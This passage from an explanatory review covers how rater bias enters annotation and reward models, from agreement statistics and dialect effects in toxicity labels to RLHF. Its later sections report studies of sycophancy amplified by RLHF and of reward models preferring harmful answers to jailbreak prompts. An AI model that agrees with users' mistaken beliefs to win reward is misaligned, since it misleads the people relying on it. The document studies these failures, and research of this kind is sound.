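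The study did not test for bias. It included no majority votes and no independent measure of how controversial the conversations were, which the researchers considered beyond the scale of their project. They also replaced usernames and profile pictures with random ones, so workers could not react to the originals.

### Checking agreement and scoring raters

Researchers who hope to detect the bias in the pattern of answers and then correct it usually start with an agreement statistic such as Cohen's *κ* (kappa), which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers in computational linguistics have often regarded a *κ* of 0.8 as a sign of good data.

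Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), tested that rule with a simulation. They generated 3,000 items with known labels, then had simulated raters either make random mistakes or use one of the five labels too often. By varying the number of mistakes, they could produce either kind of error at almost any level of *κ*. The statistic measures how much raters disagree, so it cannot distinguish harmless random error from a consistent pattern, a difference that greatly affects a model trained on the labels.

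Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking only at items on which two raters disagree. If the disagreements are random, one rater's labels on those items should not help predict the other's. If one rater tends to mistake rhetorical questions for yes/no questions, the labels will be related. This test would be useless if the only labels were "toxic" and "not toxic", because two raters who disagree always choose opposite labels. A researcher could instead check whether disagreements are more common under one kind of profile picture. Reidsma and Carletta caution that a pattern can be present even if their test doesn't detect it. Also, two raters who give the picture equal weight will have no disagreement about it to examine.

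Reliability models go further and estimate how accurate each rater is. Dawid and Skene published the best-known one in 1979, a method for combining raters' answers without knowing the correct ones. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) describes it in detail. The model assumes that each item has one hidden true label and that each rater has fixed error rates, such as a 10% chance of calling a toxic comment "not toxic". It also assumes that raters' errors are independent of one another given the true label.

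The method can begin by treating the majority's labels as provisionally correct and using them to estimate each rater's error rates. It then uses those rates to recalculate how likely each label is, giving more weight to raters who seem accurate. It repeats both steps with the new labels until the results stop changing. In the simplest version, the vote of a rater with accuracy *p* has weight log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). This weight is 2.2 for a rater who is right 90% of the time and 0.4 for one who is right 60% of the time, so one 90% rater can outvote five 60% raters.

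This works well when raters differ in skill or care. Ibrahim and colleagues report that when 39 people labelled 108 photographs of birds, majority voting got 21.3% of the labels wrong and the Dawid-Skene method got 12.0% wrong. Chen and colleagues explain that such methods come from early crowdsourcing research, which treated disagreement as random noise from unreliable perception.

When raters share a definition, their errors are no longer independent, as the method assumes they are. Suppose 60% of raters count the profile picture when judging toxicity. The majority will call many borderline comments with that picture toxic. In the next step, raters who ignored the picture will seem to have missed toxic comments, so the method will give less weight to them, even though they applied the researcher's definition. On Kohli's main dataset, the method scored 70.7%, below the 72.0% of a plain majority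 vote. Across four datasets, neither Dawid-Skene nor weighting judges by their known accuracy closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy that independent judges would have had.

Ibrahim and colleagues describe extensions that first sort raters into groups with similar answers and then combine the groups, so that many similar raters are not treated as independent. These extensions did better than the ordinary methods in a simulation with 80 raters in four groups. For the budget comment, such a method might show that the pool contains two kinds of rater, but it could not determine which kind was right.

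### Why the answers alone cannot settle it

The researcher never observes how much of a rater's perceived strength came from the words and how much from the picture. In the running example, 60% of the pool perceive the budget comment at 0.9 and 40% perceive it at 1.4. At least three explanations fit these perceptions exactly:

| Strength from the words | Weight on the picture, 60% of raters | Weight on the picture, 40% of raters | Bias |
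|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1.4 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.3 |

In the first explanation, the larger group is right and the comment is not toxic. In the second, both groups count the picture but in opposite directions, so the average is correct. In the third, the smaller group is right, the words are plainly toxic, and the other raters are lenient because of the picture. Every rater would give the same answers under all three explanations, so the agreement statistics and the results from a Dawid-Skene model would also be the same.

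If we add any number *c* times *X*ᵤ to the strength of an item's wanted features and subtract *c* from every rater's weight on the unwanted feature, the total *θ* does not change. Doing this for every comment with the picture leaves all the answers as they were, so collecting more comments or adding more raters does not help. We can learn from the answers how much the raters' weights differ, but not their average, which determines the bias. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that several explanations would fit the data equally well even with unlimited data.

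Ibrahim and colleagues discuss a simpler version of this problem within the Dawid-Skene model. If you swap "toxic" and "not toxic" throughout and reverse every rater's error rates to match, the model fits the answers just as well. Researchers usually choose between the two versions by assuming that raters are right more often than wrong. That assumption is sensible for a whole dataset, but even when it holds overall, it may be false for the borderline comments that carry an unwanted feature.

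Fixing the value of *c* requires information from outside the answers. Showing raters the same words under different pictures would provide it, because any consistent difference in perceived strength must then come from their weights.

Asking for second opinions is not enough to remove a bias that the checkers share. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, studied quality control in which people or language models check existing labels. In one of their examples, a preference label favours the longer of two answers, and the checkers may prefer longer answers too. In their model, a checker supports a correct label with probability *σ*(*w* + *Δ*) and a wrong one with probability *σ*(−*w* + *Δ*). Here *σ* converts a score into a probability, *w* measures how informative the check is, and *Δ* measures how strongly a shared bias pushes the checker towards supporting the label.

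If *w* is 1, checkers support a correct label 73% of the time when there is no bias, and a wrong label 73% of the time when the bias is 2. No number of these checks can distinguish the two cases. If 15 votes supported the label and 5 opposed it, a researcher who started from even odds and assumed independent, unbiased checkers would calculate odds of about 22,000 to 1 that the label was correct.

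A different kind of check can separate them. Suppose someone labels the item from scratch and gives more informative answers, with a *w* of 2, but has the same bias. That person would support a correct, unbiased label 88% of the time but a wrong, biased one only 50% of the time. Yang and colleagues built a system that decides when to pay for such a check. But their proof that it chooses optimally assumes the developer already knows how strongly each bias affects each type of check, and raters' answers cannot supply that information.

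Cabrera, Miller and Schneider (2014) point out in *Systematic Labeling Bias* that consistent errors can arise even with perfect raters. If the data they see are of poor quality, every rater may make the same mistake, even when their definitions are sound. The paper's method estimates the bias and corrects the labels while it trains a classifier, and it outperformed standard methods for noisy labels on simulated and real data. An unwanted definition is harder to correct this way, because the correction also needs some indication of which part of the raters' shared judgement the researcher wants to exclude.

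A more common source of outside information is a small set of "gold" labels, which experts assign by carefully following the researcher's definition. *A Methodological Guide* describes several statistical methods that compare a gold set with a much larger set of cheap labels, estimate how the cheap labels err and adjust later analyses accordingly. The gold set fixes *c* only if the experts ignore the unwanted feature. If they give the profile picture an average weight of 0.1, a successful correction would reduce the bias from 0.2 to 0.1, and nothing in either set of labels would reveal the remainder.

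## Which unwanted features have been found in real labels?

In real datasets, toxicity labels correlate with several features that researchers may not want to count, including dialect, swearing and mentions of particular groups. It is harder to show that raters gave these features weight. To attribute a shift in the labels to an unwanted feature, a researcher must first decide that the feature should have zero weight, then find a comparison in which only that feature changes. The comparison also needs enough raters to show that the shift has a consistent direction and does not come from a few strict people. Studies of human raters seldom meet all these conditions.

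### Dialect

The best-known evidence concerns African American English (AAE), a group of dialects common among Black Americans but not limited to them. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues examined two collections of tweets labelled by crowd workers, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. To estimate how likely each tweet was to be in AAE, they used a program that looks for typical words. The estimate correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection (*r* = 0.42) and with "abusive" in the larger one (*r* = 0.35).

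The way researchers gathered the tweets could explain part of this. Abusive posts make up at most 3% of Twitter, according to *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022), so dataset builders often search for them by keyword. The smaller collection started from 1,000 terms in an online database of hate speech, including "charlie", "bird" and "yankees", which usually have harmless meanings. If baseball fans who mention the Yankees seldom write in AAE, their tweets would add harmless examples in other dialects. AAE would then correlate with "offensive" even if every rater followed the researcher's definition.

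Sap, Card and colleagues ruled out a single word as the cause of most of the correlations. The exception was a weaker correlation with "hateful" in the larger collection, which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 when they left out tweets containing a reclaimed slur (one that members of the targeted group now use among themselves). Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found a similar pattern in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets. The pattern is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one collection, but it is still a correlation.

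To test the raters themselves, Sap, Card and colleagues ran an experiment on Mechanical Turk with 1,351 tweets. Some workers saw only the tweet, some also saw its estimated dialect, and others saw the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. Five workers in each condition labelled every tweet. For the AAE tweets, the share of "yes" answers was:

| What raters saw | Raters | Could offend anyone | Offends the rater |
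|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 110 | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and dialect | 143 | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and likely race | 81 | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced the first measure, but only information about race significantly reduced the second.

The words of the tweets stayed the same, so something else changed the labels. The information about dialect or race may not have been the cause, because the instructions in those two conditions also told raters that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them. Some raters may have followed that advice. Others may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, a possibility the researchers raise. They used different workers in each condition but do not say that they assigned them at random. Each worker supplied roughly 50 to 80 labels on average, so a few unusually strict or lenient people could have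 considerably influenced the results.

Whether the information made the labels more accurate depends on what they are meant to measure. A researcher who wants to know what the words mean to people who speak AAE would probably prefer the lower figures. But one who wants identical words to receive identical labels, whoever wrote them, would treat the author's race as the unwanted feature, like the profile picture on the budget comment, and conclude that the information introduced a bias.

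Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested the effect of dialect more directly, using 19 language models as raters. Törnberg wrote 20 short messages in both Standard American English and AAE, keeping the content the same, and put each question to each model 50 times. On average, the models labelled the AAE versions toxic about 9 percentage points more often, and 18 of the 19 models showed a gap in that direction. All 19 rated the AAE versions as angrier, by an average of 15 points.

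In a separate experiment, Törnberg changed only the first name of the person described in a text. Names associated with Black people raised the share of "aggressive" answers by 1.2 points, and the increase was statistically significant for only one model. When judging whether someone was hireable, the models favoured Black names by 3 points but marked down African American English (AAE) by about 30. A researcher who checked for racial bias by swapping names could therefore miss a much larger effect of dialect. These results show that dialect affects the labels language models give, at least for 20 constructed pairs, but they do not measure how much it affects human raters.

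### Raters' attitudes

If dialect or swearing matters more to some raters than to others, the labels will depend on who rates the posts. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their beliefs. Five posts contained swearing, five were in African American English (AAE), and five expressed anti-Black views. No post belonged to more than one category.

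The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less offensive (*r* = −0.51) and the less racist (*r* = −0.57) they found the anti-Black posts. For the AAE posts, the same scale had no significant relationship with offensiveness and only a very weak one with perceived racism (*r* = 0.09). Squaring the correlations for perceived racism shows that it shared about a third of its variation with the scale for the anti-Black posts, but less than 1% for the AAE posts. The paper's abstract and a review, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (October 2026), each mention both findings in one sentence, so a reader could easily take them to be equally strong. The researchers had also expected white raters to find the AAE posts more toxic than Black raters did, but the difference was small and not significant.

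A second study resembled ordinary labelling more closely, with 173 people rating 571 posts and six raters per post. Conservative raters did rate AAE posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist. However, these posts could also contain swearing or slurs, so part of the apparent reaction to dialect may have been a reaction to swearing. In the first study, conservative raters, especially those with traditional values (*r* = 0.25), had rated posts that contained swearing but no AAE as more offensive.

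The posts with swearing are a good example of definitional subjectivity, since people with different values seem to give the same feature different weights. But attitudes can't be assigned at random, and traditional raters may also differ from others in age, religion or experience of social media, which could explain the difference. The correlations also don't measure the average weight, which the bias depends on. All raters might count swearing towards toxicity, with traditional raters counting it more.

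### Specialised rater pools

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) tested whether American raters with different identities would label comments differently. They recruited one pool of African American raters, one of LGBTQ raters, and a control pool of raters who were neither. Five raters from each pool labelled each of 25,500 comments from the Civil Comments archive, which produced 382,500 sets of ratings. Two thirds of the comments were chosen because they mentioned African American or LGBTQ people.

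Overall, the pools differed very little. The control pool's odds of giving a more toxic rating were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool. At that ratio, if the LGBTQ pool called 10% of comments toxic, the control pool would call about 9.6% toxic. The difference between the control and African American pools was even smaller and could have been due to chance.

The pools disagreed more on some individual comments than these averages show, and in both directions. On about 12% of comments, the average rating of a specialised pool differed from that of the control pool by at least one point on a four-point scale. All five control raters, but none of the African American raters, labelled as toxic a comment saying that someone was "not brown enough for ya to be labeled a terrorist". The votes were reversed for a comment complaining that a news story had not mentioned that "the killer was black and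 the victims were white". The first comment seems to mock a prejudice and the second to hint at one, and the African American raters may have recognised this more readily.

Identity can't explain all of the 12%. If individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of one point, two groups of five from the same pool would differ by a point or more over 10% of the time. On the other hand, the recruitment process may have made the pools more alike. Candidates had to answer at least 75% of the screening questions correctly and saw an explanation for each one they got wrong, which could have taught everyone a similar definition.

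Comparisons like these can confuse a group that counts different features with one that is stricter about everything. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, separated the two with a statistical model from educational testing. They applied it to 50,000 social media comments that 10,000 people had rated on ten questions about hate speech. In simplified notation, the model is:

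log(odds of giving the next higher answer) = *h* − *d* − *s* − *t*

Here *h* is how hateful the comment is, *d* is how extreme the question is (a question about genocide has a higher value than one about disrespect), *s* is the rater's general reluctance to give high ratings, and *t* is the difficulty of that step on the scale. Because *s* is the same for every comment a rater sees, it cannot explain why a rater gives unexpectedly high ratings only to comments about one group. After allowing for all four terms, the researchers found that people tended to give higher ratings to comments that targeted their own racial group.

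*Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026), a later analysis of the same collection, illustrates how an overall average can hide this. White raters gave an average score of 0.07 and non-white raters 0.03, while individual scores had a standard deviation of about 2.3. The groups differed more in which cues in a comment were associated with higher scores.

Raters are not always stricter about attacks on their own group. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than group members did to content about Black people, LGBTQ people and women. Outsiders gave lower ratings only to content about Asian people. Members of a group also disagree with each other, and *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a paper on reclaimed slurs, argues that comparing a community with outsiders fails to capture this range of views.

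### Identity terms

Toxicity classifiers have given high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". It is tempting to conclude that the raters behind the training data counted the word "gay" towards toxicity, but Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, offered a different explanation. They studied 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and found that "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. About 9.6% of the comments in their test set were toxic, so a rough estimate of the share of comments containing the word that had the label "toxic" is:

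0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 58%

For "black", the same calculation gives about 11%, close to the share for all comments.

Dixon and colleagues attribute the problem to this imbalance. People often used "gay" in toxic comments, and the training data contained too few harmless uses for the model to learn the difference. They did not investigate whether the raters had made mistakes. Suppose 1,000 comments contain the word and 580 are labelled "toxic". All 580 might be insults that the raters labelled correctly, or 400 might be insults and 180 harmless comments that the raters flagged because of the word. The frequencies would be the same in both cases. Borkan and colleagues include the raters' biases, the selection of comments and the make-up of the site's users among the possible causes of such an association.

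A little evidence suggests that identity terms alone do not make people label neutral prose as toxic. To balance the training data, Dixon and colleagues added passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the overrepresented terms. They labelled 1,000 passages as a check and found that 99.5% were non-toxic. The terms might still influence how raters label heated comments.

The researchers also tested their model by inserting different identity terms into template sentences, such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything". Giving the same sentences to human raters would be a simple way to test the raters too, much like showing them one comment under different profile pictures.

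### What each design can prove

The studies use four basic designs:

| Design | Example | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly assigned information about an item | Telling some raters a tweet's dialect | The information, with any accompanying instructions, changes labels | Whether the new labels are closer to the target |
| Matched items that differ in one feature | Törnberg's messages in two dialects | The feature changes these raters' labels | Whether other raters and ordinary texts behave the same way |
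| Comparison of rater groups | Goyal and colleagues' three pools | The groups label the same items differently | Why they differ, and which group is closer to the target |
| Correlation in finished data | Dixon and colleagues' word counts | The feature and the label occur together | Whether raters gave the feature any weight |

Matched items come closest to measuring the bias directly. If raters report perceived strength and the researcher wants the feature to have zero weight, the average difference between the two versions' ratings is the bias from that feature.

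Comparing groups cannot provide this, because the target drops out of the calculation. If one group's average is *A*, the other's is *B* and the target is *T*, the difference between their errors is:

(*A* − *T*) − (*B* − *T*) = *A* − *B*

The result is the same whatever *T* is, so we cannot use it to determine whether the first group, the second, or both are wrong.

Which ratings of the comment about being "not brown enough" count as errors depends on the target. If the target is how African American readers would judge the comment, the control pool's unanimous "toxic" is an error. If the target is the judgement of the average American, the African American pool's answers are far from it. African Americans made up about 13% of the US population in the figures Goyal and colleagues used, so if the two pools were representative, about 87% of Americans would call the comment toxic. Goyal and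 colleagues favour giving more say to the people a comment is about, but that is a choice of target and can't be settled from the ratings. For this reason, Sachdeva and colleagues use the word "sensitivity" instead of "bias".

### Which findings have held up

Recent work has weakened the case for broad differences between demographic groups. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed datasets on hate speech and offensive language with a model that gives each rater a personal baseline. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no rater characteristic, such as gender, race or education, had a clear effect by itself. An earlier analysis of one of these datasets had found such effects, and Maurer and colleagues suggest this may be because it lacked personal baselines. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) similarly found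 no significant effect of a rater's gender once the model allowed for variation between raters and between tweets.

A personal baseline matters because labels from one rater resemble each other. Suppose a dataset has ten older raters who each label 50 comments, and two of them are very strict. An analyst whose model treats the 500 labels as independent could easily conclude that older people are strict, even though the evidence comes from only ten people. The attitude studies by Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues are less prone to this error because the first compared one average per person and category of post, and the second included a baseline for each rater.

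Maurer and colleagues found clearer effects for features of the text than for raters' demographics. Hateful words and names of nationalities, religions or political groups helped predict offensiveness ratings. In one dataset, the number of hateful words affected older raters' answers more than younger raters', as we would expect if the two groups weighted those words differently. But the method shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero, so it could have missed small demographic effects. The patterns also varied considerably between datasets.

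Demographic categories may also be a poor guide to what raters have in mind when they label. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) had 104 people rate the harmfulness of ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. Before labelling, 60 of them read a short scenario, discussed their own experiences with a chatbot and received a written summary of the conversation. Their average rating was 3.12 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.78 for the others, and they called posts "clearly harmful" almost twice as often (17.3% against 9.5%). Recruiting people for relevant experience made no detectable difference to the ratings.

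The preparation may have led raters to think the researchers wanted them to notice harm. Munir and colleagues consider this less likely because agreement between raters fell, whereas a hint should have pushed everyone towards the same answer. Their argument is only moderately convincing, because agreement would also fall if some raters took the hint and others ignored it. Munir and colleagues also chose posts that were especially likely to divide readers, so they regard the effect as an upper limit for ordinary data.

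The dialect findings are harder to assess. Törnberg's results support them for language models, but *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* still relies on older studies of dialect and raters' attitudes for its argument about human labels. The correlation between dialect and toxicity labels is well documented, but how much of it comes from raters giving weight to dialect remains uncertain.

As language models do more of the labelling, they may introduce unwanted features of their own. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected 6,731 YouTube comments in three Arabic dialects and had three native speakers of the relevant dialect label each one for sexism. Compared with the raters' majority label, GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, flagged too many comments that merely dealt with gender, such as religious advice about modest dress or neutral debate about the roles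 of men and women. Giving it the raters' definition reduced the problem but did not remove it. However, the raters may have been lenient towards views common in their own communities.

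## What does a model trained on such labels learn?

A toxicity classifier can learn the right rule even when many of its labels are randomly wrong. But if the mistakes are mainly on comments with an unwanted feature, and are all in the same direction, the classifier learns a different rule for those comments. Similarly, if raters' mistakes favor answers with the feature, a reward model learns to score answers higher for having it. A chatbot trained on that score can then end up producing the feature far more often than raters chose it.

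### Random mistakes and one-way mistakes

A classifier uses a comment's observable features to estimate how likely the comment is to be toxic. Let *η* (eta) be the true probability, meaning the share of comments with the same features that are toxic under the researcher's definition. The classifier makes the fewest mistakes if it calls a comment toxic when *η* is above 50%.

Suppose raters reverse each label with probability *ρ* (rho), regardless of the comment. A comment then gets the label "toxic" either because it is toxic and the label survives, or because it is not toxic and the label flips. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, give the resulting probability:

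observed probability = (1 − 2*ρ*)*η* + *ρ*

At *ρ* = 0.2, a true probability of 70% becomes 62%, and 30% becomes 38%. Every probability moves towards 50% but none crosses it, so the 50% boundary stays where it was. The same holds for any *ρ* below one half, and *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) extends the result to more than two classes. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves that the boundary also stays in place when the flip rate varies between comments, as long as each comment's label is equally likely to flip in either direction, with a probability below one half. Raters can therefore make more mistakes on confusing comments without moving the boundary.

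These results assume plenty of data and a flexible model. Van Rooyen and colleagues cite a 2010 proof by Long and Servedio that even a little random noise can reduce common linear classifiers to guessing, at least on specially constructed data. The earlier results also apply only to the 50% boundary. Suppose a site removes a comment only when its probability of being toxic is above 90%. With a flip rate of 0.2, the probability that a comment is labelled toxic never exceeds 80%, so a filter trained on these labels would remove nothing. A formula from Menon and colleagues gives a corrected cut-off of 74%, but the site needs to know the flip rate to use it.

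Now suppose raters make mistakes only on non-toxic comments that come with a particular profile picture, and call 20% of those toxic. For comments with the picture, the observed probability becomes:

observed probability = *η* + 0.2(1 − *η*)

This passes 50% as soon as *η* passes 37.5%. The classifier will therefore call a comment with the picture toxic at a true probability of 40%, while the same words without the picture would need more than 50%. The boundary moves faster as the flip rate rises:

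| Share of non-toxic comments with the picture that raters call toxic | True probability above which the classifier calls them toxic |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 44.4% |
| 20% | 37.5% |
| 30% | 28.6% |
| 40% | 16.7% |
| 50% | 0% |

A constant flip rate is a simplification. In the earlier example, the picture could change a rater's vote only on borderline comments, whose words fell a little short of the threshold. The average flip rate is therefore misleading, because the position of the boundary depends on the rate among borderline comments. Raters might wrongly flag only 5% of all non-toxic comments with the picture but 40% of the borderline ones.

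Overall accuracy can obscure the harm. Take 1,000 comments with the picture and 1,000 without, each with a 45% true probability of being toxic. The correct rule lets them all through and misses 450 toxic comments in each group. The biased classifier flags every comment with the picture, which lowers accuracy on that group from 55% to 45%. That drop may not look alarming, but authors in that group lose all 550 of their acceptable comments, while those in the other group lose none.

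A test set labelled by the same raters would make the biased classifier look better than the correct one. The raters would label about 560 of the 1,000 comments with the picture as toxic, so a classifier that flagged them all would score 56% and one that flagged none would score 44%.

*Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) distinguishes noise that depends only on an item's true class from noise that depends on the item's own features. When an unwanted feature influences the labels, the noise is of the second kind, which is much harder to correct. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, proved that no training method can reliably overcome it without some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data. Without these, ordinary training does about as well as any other method in the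 worst case.

*Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) considers simpler noise, where errors depend only on the true class but occur at unknown rates. The labels then determine the best classifier only if there are two equally common classes. Toxicity data usually do not meet this condition, because toxic comments are a small minority. This is another version of the identification problem, so more labels would not solve it.

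The classifier can apply a separate boundary only if its input shows which comments have the picture. Removing the picture would prevent this if the rest of the input contained no proxy for it.

### From preference labels to a reward

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends on the rewards, *r*, that the reward model gives them:

P(A preferred to B) = e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B))

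During training, the developer adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. If A wins 60% of its comparisons with B, the best fit puts A's reward about 0.4 above B's, because the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4 is about 0.4.

Suppose now that raters perceive an answer's strength as *T*, its helpfulness under the researcher's definition, plus an unwanted feature *X*ᵤ multiplied by their weight on it, *ω*ᵤ. If they all share the same weight, the logarithm of the odds that A wins is:

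log odds = *T*(A) − *T*(B) + *ω*ᵤ(*X*ᵤ(A) − *X*ᵤ(B))

The reward that fits these choices exactly is *r* = *T* + *ω*ᵤ*X*ᵤ. If raters give each extra hundred words a weight of 0.2, the reward model will add 0.2 for each extra hundred words, even in answers that no rater has seen.

If raters' weights differ modestly, the result is roughly the same as if every rater had the average weight. Suppose half the raters ignore length and half give it a weight of 0.4 per hundred words. An answer that is 200 words longer but otherwise equal wins 50% of comparisons among the first half and 69% among the second, or 59.5% overall. If every rater gave length a weight of 0.2, the answer would win 59.9%. Length would earn no reward if raters' opposing weights balanced.

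A preference label records which answer a rater chose but not why. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave reward models some possible reasons. They used HH-RLHF, a public collection of comparisons from Anthropic, and added each answer's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal and how closely it matched the request. AUC, a measure of how well the models predicted raters' choices, rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. A higher AUC is good evidence that a model predicts raters better but little evidence of how close its reward is to the target, because a model can also raise its score by learning more precisely how much raters like long answers.

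### Why training exaggerates a mild preference

Developers usually train a chatbot to earn a high reward without straying too far from the model they started with. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal solution to this problem, in which the probability of each answer changes as follows:

new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(*β* × reward)

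The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and *β* (beta) measures how strongly training favours answers with a high reward. Suppose the starting model gives two equally helpful answers equally often, and one is 200 words longer. Raters chose the longer one 60% of the time, so its reward is 0.4 higher.

| Training pressure, *β* | How often the chatbot gives the longer answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
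| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 98% |

At a *β* of 1, the chatbot gives the longer answer about as often as raters chose it. At 10, it gives the longer answer almost every time, even if raters had only a mild preference for it. The result also depends on the starting model, because this kind of training can only reweight answers the model already gives. If the starting model gave the longer answer 1% of the time, a *β* of 5 would raise that to about 7%.

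Training amplifies wanted qualities in the same way. If the shorter answer were better by 0.5 under the researcher's definition, its total reward would be 0.1 higher despite the bonus for length, and training would make it more common. The unwanted feature therefore changes the outcome mainly when answers are close in quality.

Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a previous answer. For each question, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the answers that agreed with the user had the higher average reward.

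They then sampled several ordinary answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy increased on the questions where the reward models scored agreement higher and decreased on the others. This is good evidence that rewards affect behaviour, but weaker evidence that labels affect rewards, because the experiment did not measure what the reward models' raters had preferred. A reward model might score an agreeing answer higher simply because it fails to detect that the answer is false.

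Shapira and colleagues rely on a proof for the step from labels to reward. It implies that raters may choose agreement in most comparisons and still produce a reward that favours correction, because a few strong rejections can outweigh many mild preferences. Suppose agreeing answers win 55% of the time in nine kinds of comparison and 10% of the time in a tenth. Each of the nine contributes about 0.2 in log odds, for a total of 1.8, but the tenth contributes −2.2, so the sum is about −0.4 and the reward favours correction.

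A developer who can detect the unwanted feature could subtract a penalty from the reward. In the example about length, a penalty of 0.4 on the longer answer would cancel the bonus. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change that keeps agreement from becoming more common than it was in the starting model, but they did not test it. This approach also needs a reliable detector of agreement, because a chatbot trained against an imperfect one may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

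### When the reward model cannot tell raters apart

Reward models usually have no information about who made each choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the model's input. A rater's personal definition of helpfulness is one example.

They proved that when a standard reward model learns from unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, it ranks answers by Borda count, a measure from the theory of voting:

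Borda count of A = the average, over all alternatives B, of P(A preferred to B)

The count records how often raters choose an answer, but not how strongly they prefer it. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' choices. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income Americans pay for college. Suppose including this information makes an answer 1 point less useful to each high-income student and 10 points more useful to each low-income student. If 80% of the customers have high incomes, including it raises average usefulness by 1.2 points, but answers with the information lose 80% of their comparisons with answers that omit it, so the reward model learns to prefer answers that leave it out.

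This seems to conflict with the earlier calculation, in which the reward closely followed the raters' average weight, but the two cases differ in how decisively raters choose. Suppose a cautious answer is better than a confident one by 0.1, but four raters in ten give the confident tone a weight of 0.5 and the rest give it none. On average, the raters perceive the confident answer as better by 0.1. If each rater always picks the answer they perceive as better, the cautious answer wins 60% of the time and gets the higher reward. If raters waver over small differences, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, their choices also reflect how strongly they prefer an answer, so the confident answer wins about 52% of the time and gets the higher reward.

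Siththaranjan and colleagues identify conditions under which a reward model ranks answers by their average usefulness. Broadly, raters' disagreement has to follow the same pattern for every answer. An unwanted feature can easily break this condition, because raters who weight it differently will disagree more about the answers that have it. They also proved that no method can always recover the average ranking from comparisons alone.

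They tested the theory on HH-RLHF. For half its comparisons, raters had looked for the more helpful answer, and for the other half the more harmless one. A reward model trained on both halves does not know which criterion applied to a given pair. The researchers checked how often each model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules:

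| Labels used for training | Preferred the harmful answer | Matched raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model learns a compromise that matches neither group of raters' judgments. To detect such conflicts, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of possible scores for each answer. In one version, the answers' average scores accounted for 63% of the variation in usefulness when the model was trained on helpfulness labels, 53% when it was trained on harmlessness labels, and only 41% when it was trained on both. Judging each answer by the low end of its range reduced the share of harmful preferences to 13.4%, and accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%.

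This method is useful when raters apply different definitions and nobody has recorded this. But like an agreement statistic, it cannot be used to detect a weight that all raters share or to determine which definition the developer intended. Preferring the low end of the range is sensible when one criterion is safety, but it would also penalise an answer that some raters disliked for an irrelevant reason.

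### One word, several constructs

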